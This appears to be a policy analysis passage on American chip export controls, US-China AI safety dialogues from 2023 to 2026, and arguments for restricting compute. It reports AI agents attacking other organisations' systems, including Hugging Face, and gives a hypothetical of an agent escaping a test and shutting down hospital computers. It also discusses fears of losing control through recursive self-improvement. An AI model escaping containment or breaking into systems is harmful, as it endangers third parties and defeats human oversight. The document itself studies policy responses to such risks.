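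Press reports in 2026 also described moves in China to keep the country's most capable models closed. Fear of cyberattacks could explain these moves too. In a British and American test on a simulated corporate network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model like Kimi K3 can use it for such attacks, including against Chinese companies. Profit is another possible motive. Alibaba had already kept the weights of its flagship Qwen3-Max private in 2025, which let it charge for access.

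Chip controls are a less likely cause of closed models, because they give Chinese developers a reason to publish. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still win users by letting them run its models on their own hardware. If Beijing did close China's best models, foreign researchers would lose one of their few independent sources on Chinese computing power. Unemployment Labs could find traces of Blackwell chips only because the developers had published their models' parameters.

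## What the two governments say and do in AI talks

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2024, and these talks are the most direct evidence of whether the chip controls have damaged mutual trust. The talks are hard to interpret because officials choose their words partly to win concessions, and most accounts of the closed meetings come from Americans.

### Geneva, May 2024

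President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, four weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who were there later told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and wanted to discuss the danger of AI systems escaping human control. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed this danger as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which the Chinese considered an attempt to hold their country back.

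Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This fits the claim that denying China chips makes it suspicious of safety proposals. But Sullivan was describing a reaction to all American proposals for limits, including those unrelated to chips. He had also helped design the controls, so he had some reason to present the suspicion as a settled Chinese attitude rather than a result of his own policy.

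Official statements from the time make the meeting, which was about shared risks, look less one-sided, because both delegations brought grievances. Keaten and Chan, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported that the American envoys raised "the misuse of AI" by China, while the Chinese protested against "restrictions and pressure".

Sullivan also gave an explanation that doesn't involve trust. He said Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), so losing control of AI seemed abstract to them and had little to do with how they expected AI to spread through China. If he is right, the Geneva talks would have disappointed the Americans even without the chip export controls. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is really uninterested in AGI or unaware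 of its risks.

The two governments discussed a second round that August, but it never took place under Biden.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US was tightening its chip controls at the time, and BIS issued its next package 16 days later. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

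The agreement is good evidence that chip controls don't rule out every deal on AI safety, but it is weaker evidence of trust. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, so only China's position was new, and neither country was known to want a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons. Neither had to give anything up or admit inspectors, so the agreement was not what Kydd calls a costly signal.

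### The dialogue of 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. According to the Los Angeles Times, the administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

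Relations over AI were tense at the time. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that the White House had recently accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. The talks on an emergency channel began within weeks of Mythos, and officials named the model as the reason. Washington had also loosened its chip rules in January, which might have helped.

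Before the dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy suggested that leaving chip exports to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere". He was speaking as a scholar, not for the government, but his advice implies that raising the chip dispute would make the talks more tense, and that China could discuss safety without settling the dispute first.

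Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, and China's commerce ministry called the result the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to ifeng's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The two presidents then agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

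The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's description of the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's "risks and benefits". That description did not include chip controls, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that loosening them was one of Xi's main requests that week. But Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, so either can easily link a safety question to a commercial one.

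The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. They also differed on how AI should be controlled. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always stay under human control. Trump had told the United Nations that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Days later, according to Xinhua, a Chinese spokesman said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, though China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

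Xi is addressing other countries as well as the United States. In July China launched an international AI organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a veiled attack on the chip controls. China can use this complaint to win support from developing countries whether or not its officials believe American safety proposals are a trap.

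### A safety proposal that included chip controls

Ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay relevant to Sullivan's remark. He called for AI development to slow down and said a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip controls.

Beijing reacted angrily. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. It objected to the containment, which Amodei had in fact proposed, so Chinese readers did not have to imagine a hidden motive.

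Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the American government, but the reaction shows that chip controls can easily discredit a safety proposal when the same person proposes both. The official talks still went ahead, and Bessent and He held their first AI dialogue about a week later. Around the same time, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI.

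### A chip rule three days before Shenzhen

Just before the November summit, Bessent helped to restrict China's computing power while leading the American side of the safety dialogue. On 10 November he said in a speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council.

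The controls did not stop the two governments from discussing AI safety that week. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader, and the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi said both countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China's ministries objected to the rule, but chips did not appear in the official Chinese account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

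Military talks also continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters between their forces. The meeting began two days after the chip rule. Progress on a written agreement to prevent accidents had been slow, but the article attributes this to disagreements inside the American government.

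The summit's outcome on AI is less clear. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed never to start a major military operation without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not said whether a commander would approve a whole operation once or confirm every strike. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Bessent may have been describing a firm understanding, or turning a general remark by Xi into something more specific.

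Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

UDN reported in November that the two sides had confirmed that the next round of the AI dialogue would be held on the 27th. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it achieved.

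Beijing had other reasons to stay polite. It wanted to protect the trade truce and had been extending its pause on mineral restrictions. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* adds that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. In the newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes Trump as Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls. On that view, the warmth in Shenzhen was partly bargaining over chips and is weak evidence of whether Xi trusts American intentions.

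American divisions also seem to have worried Chinese officials. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China. Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington, she said, and "don't really know who they can talk to". This problem differs from fear of a trap, because Bessent could be sincere about safety and still be unable to commit the Commerce Department or the new Congress that takes office in January.

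### What an incident channel would have to do

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down computers in a Chinese hospital, Chinese investigators who traced the attack to American servers would have to decide whether it was deliberate. A call from Washington could help, but only if it came quickly and the Chinese side believed it.

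Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described to VOA what the two governments would need first:

1. Each government requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.
3. Each side assigns technical staff to handle the reports.

It is unclear even what would count as an "incident." Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times' preview of the talks, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks a report of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

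A direct line between the two governments doesn't guarantee that either will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The chip controls could discourage Chinese companies from reporting accidents through it. A company that reported one might have to explain which model was involved, where it was running and on what hardware. If the hardware included banned Blackwell chips, the company would have reason to stay silent even if it believed that the Americans wanted to prevent accidents. Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, but Congress would be hard to persuade and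 Beijing might not believe the promise.

### Why a country short of chips might refuse to slow down

Chip controls could make an agreement harder even without affecting trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that American AI companies are preoccupied with using AI to build better AI. Some of their leaders fear that a "takeoff", in which this process becomes so fast that people lose control of it, may be close. Chan says Chinese companies are working on the same methods but consider takeoff a long way off, because they have limited computing power and progress more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so they see little reason to slow down. Their companies are trying to speed up and catch up with American ones.

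The country that is behind also has more to lose from a pause. If American models are seven months ahead when both countries stop building stronger ones, American companies keep that lead for as long as the pause lasts. Even if the Chinese government took the danger as seriously as Washington, it might prefer to catch up before pausing.

Chan infers what Chinese developers believe from their behaviour and from Chinese policy, not from a survey. Remler, by contrast, says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leading developers think they may never catch up with the Americans. People in that position may fully understand how powerful AI is becoming. They would have reason to resist a slowdown because they are behind, whenever they expect takeoff.

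Chinese views of AI risk are also changing. Chan notes that Xi spoke of the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026. A senior official at China's internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the incidents in which American AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Chinese state media had covered the Hugging Face attack widely. Accidents abroad seem to have made the danger more believable, even though Chinese companies, still short of chips, lacked the computing power to produce the most advanced models themselves.

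Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. His point suggests that a larger lead might make China readier to accept limits because it would have less hope of winning, while Chan's suggests that it could make China less interested because the danger would seem further away. The talks don't show which effect is stronger, since the lead has not changed enough between meetings to compare them.

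The lead may have a clearer effect on Washington. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks, which is one of the better arguments that the controls help diplomacy. But the lead has not made Washington willing to slow down. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said before the May summit that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with one winner. That belief is an obstacle to any slowdown, as is Chinese suspicion.

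### Cause of distrust or subject of bargaining

If chip controls were the main cause of China's distrust, AI talks should go badly after Washington tightens them and better after it loosens them. The meetings don't follow that pattern very closely:

| Meeting | Chip controls at the time | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Tightened four weeks earlier | Agreement to hold talks |
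| Geneva, May 2024 | No major change since October 2023 | Complaints from both sides |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened 16 days later | People to control the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 sales allowed since January | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | H200 sales still allowed | Incident channel and further talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | Statements on human control, with no published rules |

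The Geneva meeting was the worst of these, although the export controls had changed little in the previous seven months. The most concrete progress came in 2026, while H200 sales were legal, but Mythos is a better explanation for the timing. Six meetings are too few to show that the controls had no effect, especially as they took place under two US presidents with very different attitudes to China.

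Other disputes have disrupted talks more visibly. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, China cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. None of the main chip rules led to a comparable break. China's complaints about American technology policy also go beyond chips. On the day of the remote-access rule, it criticised a new agreement between the United States and nine partners to protect AI supply chains and called for an end to exclusive "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026).

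Many in Washington distrust China because they believe it gained an unfair advantage from earlier agreements, including its entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration on cybersecurity. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China gets easier terms by saying it is behind. Officials who remember this may see a Chinese complaint about chips as another negotiating tactic. The controls have also added to American suspicion indirectly by creating a market for smuggled chips, since each smuggling case gives American officials another reason to doubt Chinese companies.

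The controls seem to have deepened an existing distrust rather than created it. They matter most when Washington asks China to limit its own AI development, because Chinese officials can point out that the controls already try to limit it. They matter less when both countries fear the same accident and neither has to give up computing power. Beijing also uses the controls as a bargaining point, but its anger may still be real, since a government can resent a policy and still put the complaint aside when it wants a tariff cut.

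Public statements can't show how much of officials' objection to the chip controls is resentment and how much is bargaining. Confidential interviews with Chinese officials and researchers would be better evidence, if they asked separately about chip policy and about cooperation on accidents. An actual offer would be better still. If Washington offered to ease a chip rule in return for inspections of large data centres and China refused, that would suggest that the controls were not the main obstacle. If China accepted, that would suggest that it wanted the controls eased enough to allow inspections. No agreement so far includes any inspections.

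Some people close to the talks would start with much smaller steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a realistic first step is for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says easier deals, such as farm trade, could build more mutual trust before the two sides attempt AI and chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, two months before the grace period in the remote-access rule ends. If China keeps attending the AI dialogue after its companies start losing their rented chips, the talks will have continued despite a more serious restriction than any imposed during them so far.

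## The safety case for restricting compute

Talks between Washington and Beijing have not limited how fast either country develops AI. Some people who want a slowdown therefore support chip controls, which don't require China's consent. They argue that if China is far enough behind, American developers can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead.

### The premises

The argument depends on five claims:

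1. Chip controls widen the American lead, or stop it from shrinking.
2. A wider lead gives American developers time to slow down without China overtaking them.
3. They spend that time on safety.
4. China does not respond by sabotaging American projects or by cutting its own safety work.
5. The distrust that the controls cause costs less than the time is worth.

The case depends on all of the first three claims, because the controls lead to no extra safety work if any of them is false. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

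The fourth claim is stronger than the case needs. If Chinese developers skipped a few tests because of the controls, the time gained could still outweigh the harm. But sabotage of American data centres could wipe out the lead. The fifth claim is necessary, but supporters only have to show that the damage to trust is smaller than the benefit.

Even if American developers never slowed down, each extra month of Chinese lag would give software companies more time to repair flaws before anyone could download a model able to exploit them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, any danger from the most powerful American models should appear in Chinese ones about six months later. The extra repair time strengthens the case for restricting compute, but supporters hope for a much larger benefit, which is time to learn how to control far more capable systems.

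### Slowing down while keeping the controls

The best-known version of the case is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that angered Beijing in September 2026. It gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

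He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law or other rules get in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

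Amodei called for keeping the chip controls, ending sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and acting against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". His plan pairs the controls with a slowdown because, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*, he accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own.

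This version of the argument is better than most because it includes outside evaluators, who would have access to a company's training process and could report whether it used its lead for safety. Other versions assume that developers will do so. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but President Trump had already rejected a slowdown. If Congress tightened the chip controls and ignored the rest of the plan, the United States would have a larger lead and no commitment to use it for safety.

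The American lead is also too short for the plan. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but China is only six or seven months behind. If American developers lost a year and Chinese developers lost no time, China would end up five or six months ahead. In its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the company thought that closing gaps in the controls and deterring distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which a slowdown of one to two years would use up.

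Chinese developers would probably lose some time too, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. It also considers two ways of slowing down:

- **Holding back finished models.** If American companies kept new models private for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the lead might hardly change. But American models would keep getting more capable inside the companies, which is where Amodei fears a loss of control.
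- **Limiting computing power or automated research.** This would slow progress itself. It would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power and China is short of chips.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise predicts that a slowdown by the United States alone would slow China too. If that is right, the United States would not need a large lead to slow down. Extra chip controls would then be less necessary, although existing controls are part of why China has to follow so closely.

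Amodei's plan is weakest on trust. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. An analysis from Fudan University examined the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals. These critics have reason to discredit an American rival, but Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition. The same proposal might seem more sincere if it came from a government or a research group that sells no AI.

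### Trading the controls for an agreement

Washington could instead offer to lift some of the controls if China, for example, admitted inspectors to its largest data centres or limited the size of its training runs. This version of the case doesn't depend on American developers using a lead well. It works only if China wants better chips more than it dislikes the conditions, and if Washington is willing to let China buy them.

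Lifting export controls in exchange for Chinese limits on AI is hard to combine with Amodei's version of the argument, since the controls would no longer protect the US lead. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would need another reason to accept limits, such as its own fear of accidents. According to gu-log, Anthropic expected a large lead to give democracies more leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts. A country that is far behind may well be readier to negotiate, but it may also suspect that an agreement would keep it behind.

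A government could keep the controls now and trade them later, but they lose value as China learns to make its own chips. Beijing has already turned away most of the H200s it could have bought, so offering older chips would probably achieve little. Congress may also rule out offering newer ones by passing the AI Overwatch Act.

Chips can also be traded for things other than inspections. In 2025 the Trump administration used the H20 chip to bargain for rare-earth minerals. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, told NDTV that leaders have to weigh AI against every other issue, "from the war in Iran to rare earths". China has leverage in such a deal from both its minerals and, as Kyle Chan notes, the many components it supplies to American data centres. If Washington trades chips for minerals each time there is a shortage, it will have fewer left to trade for inspections.

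### Chips for countries with safety rules

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making a country's access to chips depend on its safety rules. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can receive civilian nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for the most powerful AI systems. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips.

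Belfield would build the agreement in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a registry.
2. Suppliers record who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves.
4. The registry and the checks support the agency's inspections.

Governments could apply the same idea at home by denying large numbers of chips to any company that rejected oversight. Belfield thinks this approach suits chips even better than nuclear materials because chips have so few suppliers. Each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three.

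This proposal has an advantage for trust over today's controls because China would know what it had to do to qualify, and the same test would apply to Saudi Arabia or Brazil. It would also directly encourage safety work in China, rather than relying on American developers to do enough for everyone.

The agreement would be much less equal in practice. China could lose its imports if inspectors found a breach, but the United States designs the chips and would be hard to punish. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory withhold manufacturing, chipmaking machines or memory from American companies, though it is hard to imagine them doing so. Belfield also presents the agreement as an extension of the existing export controls. He discusses it alongside a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase.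 Chinese officials could reasonably see the whole package as an American club. They would be more likely to join if they had helped write the rules.

Belfield wrote in September 2024, before Chinese companies had made much progress with their own AI chips. He accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if more computing power stopped producing better AI, if better methods greatly reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. A country that made enough good chips itself would also have little reason to join. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and by then China could easily have stopped needing imported chips.

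### Objections and replies

Rendall and colleagues oppose any race towards superintelligence because they see three risks in it. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, for example if a government feared, even wrongly, that its rival's AI would soon be able to find and destroy its nuclear submarines. And people might lose control of the AI, whichever country built it. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to improve safety both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race.

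Supporters of controls can accept much of this advice, since they want American developers to slow down. They can add that a close race is the worst kind. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, argued in 2024 that two nearly level rivals will abandon caution because each fears the other's success. Chip controls slow one rival without speeding up the other, so they might prevent a close race.

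That is a fair answer to the risk of losing control of AI but a poor one to the risk of war. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with a single winner makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan. A one-year lead that American developers use for testing would threaten China much less than a lead "as large as possible". Supporters of the controls could reduce the danger by stating how large a lead is enough.

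Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, challenges the claim that the time gained by restricting compute will go to safety. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules to beat a rival. In his view, this rests on the false assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that speed makes a country more secure. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that good rules can help an industry by making investors less uncertain.

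Abiri criticises deregulation, not chip controls, but politicians often defend both by pointing to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race. After Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Voters and legislators who accept chip controls because they see China as a threat may therefore reject safety rules for the same reason.

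One safety argument for chip controls is that they preserve a US lead large enough for American developers to follow safety rules without falling behind China. In a statement on American AI leadership, Anthropic wrote that the real danger to the lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", not a state safety law. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety rules would reduce American developers' progress by perhaps 1% or 2%. A 2% reduction would turn a tenfold advantage in computing power into a 9.8-fold one.

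The reply works well for testing and reporting rules, but a slowdown of a year or more would cost far more than 2%. It also shows only that someone could consistently support both chip controls and safety rules, while Abiri is concerned with what governments will do. Political positions aren't always consistent. Woodhouse points out in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that David Sacks cited the Chinese threat as a reason to avoid regulation but wanted Nvidia to sell China all but its latest chips.

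A third group of critics doubts that the controls will preserve the lead. Chatham House gives three reasons why chips limit AI less than they used to: smuggling is hard to stop, better methods let developers use less computing power, and countries now compete to spread AI through their economies as well as to build the best model. The last reason matters for prosperity but hardly affects the safety case, which concerns only the most capable models.

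The other two are more serious. Supporters reply that controls can work without being perfect. In testimony to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could help China close the gap. Better methods may matter just as much, but border checks can't stop them. The United States still has at least ten times as much computing power as China, and it can use the same methods.

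Chatham House wants to keep the export controls and add other measures. Governments would set thresholds for the computing power used in training, restrict large-scale use of powerful models, and check who rents chips through the cloud. Evading all three would be much harder than evading one. Some of these measures could also support a safety agreement, since a cloud company that knows its customers can report an unusually large training run.

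### How soon very capable AI arrives

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the decision to sell China the H200. It accepted that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were only a few years away, since a short delay could then decide who built it first. But it argued that progress had plateaued. If so, the controls would mainly cut American companies out of a huge market and let Chinese chipmakers take their place.

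Jake Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts". In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, he and Tal Feldman wrote that the right policy depends heavily on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence. If it is, they argued, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

AI progress does not seem to have plateaued in the rest of 2026 after Brookings published its article in February. Mythos alarmed both governments that spring, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He had an interest in saying so because his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the evidence from the two earlier events doesn't depend on his word.

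Brookings also cited Zhipu's GLM-5 as a strong model built entirely with Chinese chips. But in November, researchers at Unemployment Labs found traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips in the newest Zhipu model they examined.

Even so, rapid progress in 2026 doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. A policy therefore has to make sense for a wide range of possible arrival dates.

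Even a delay of months could matter a great deal if very capable AI is two or three years away, and new Chinese chip factories would open too late to make up for it. If very capable AI is ten or more years away, China has time to replace American chips, and the distrust created by the controls may outlast the American lead.

To see how this works, suppose that:

- Chinese models would trail by 4 months without the controls and by 12 months with them, so the controls add 8 months.
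- Chinese chipmakers begin to catch up in 2030 and finish replacing American chips in 2034. The extra 8 months shrink steadily to zero over those four years.
- An agreement to slow down would give both countries 24 months for safety work. Distrust over the controls cuts the chance of such an agreement from 30% to 15%, for an expected loss of 3.6 months (15% of 24).

| Very capable AI arrives in | Lead added by the controls | Net time for safety if developers use all of it | Net time if they use half |
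|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8 months | +4.4 months | +0.4 months |
| 2032 | 4 months | +0.4 months | −1.6 months |
| 2037 | None | −3.6 months | −3.6 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the effect of the controls depends on more than the date. Even in 2029, the controls hardly help if developers spend half of the extra time on something else. The table may also undervalue the controls in the 2029 case, because the two governments would have little time to negotiate an agreement with or without them. And if the controls worked as leverage, raising the chance of an agreement from 30% to 40%, the loss of 3.6 months would become a gain of 2.4 months.

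The substitution date also depends on policy. China has been importing about 90 immersion lithography machines a year, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, says China could approach or even match American production of AI chips within a decade if it keeps buying them at this rate. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* reports that his think tank projects that if these exports stopped now, China might be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

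Someone who expects very capable AI in the 2030s therefore has reason to care more about chipmaking machines than about chips. In the example, suppose a ban on machines delayed the catch-up by six years, so that it ran from 2036 to 2040. The controls would then still add 6 months in 2037, for a net gain of 2.4 months if developers used all 6 months for safety. The gain would vanish if the tougher policy cut the chance of an agreement by 25 percentage points instead of 15. Brown thinks Beijing would be less likely to retaliate against a gradual restriction than a sudden one. His forecast assumes that Chinese lithography machines will remain much worse than ASML's, and that the Netherlands and Japan will cooperate.

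### Designs and their effect on trust

Controls can leave China with quite different expectations even if they deny it the same number of chips today.

| Design | What Beijing can expect | Likely effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket denial | No advanced chips, whatever China does | Harmful, but with few surprises |
| Selling older chips | Some chips, until Washington changes its mind | Small |
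| Renting out computing power | Good chips that Washington can cut off at short notice | Depends on the contract and on who watches the data |
| Published conditions for removal | Better chips after China takes stated steps | Helpful if both sides keep their word |

Blanket denial gives China the strongest reason to make its own chips and no reason to accept inspections. Its one merit is consistency, which would spare Chinese companies the repeated reversals they faced over the H20.

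Trump and Sacks said that selling older chips to China would keep the country dependent and hurt Huawei. That gives China little reason to see the sales as a friendly gesture, and Beijing responded by limiting the imports. The sales also do little for safety unless they come with a condition about how Chinese developers test their models.

Renting chips to Chinese developers is often seen as a loophole, but it has advantages over selling them. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that letting Chinese developers use chips in foreign data centres was a deliberate trade-off that drew customers away from Chinese chip factories and may have let the United States examine data passing through friendly countries. The owner of a data centre can also stop a dangerous training run, which a seller cannot do after shipping the chips to China.

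These advantages for Washington would worry Beijing. A Chinese developer that rents its chips risks both espionage and a sudden loss of access like the one the November 2026 rule threatens. A more trustworthy arrangement would guarantee access for several years, list the only reasons for cutting it off, and let a neutral operator check the size of training runs without reading the data.

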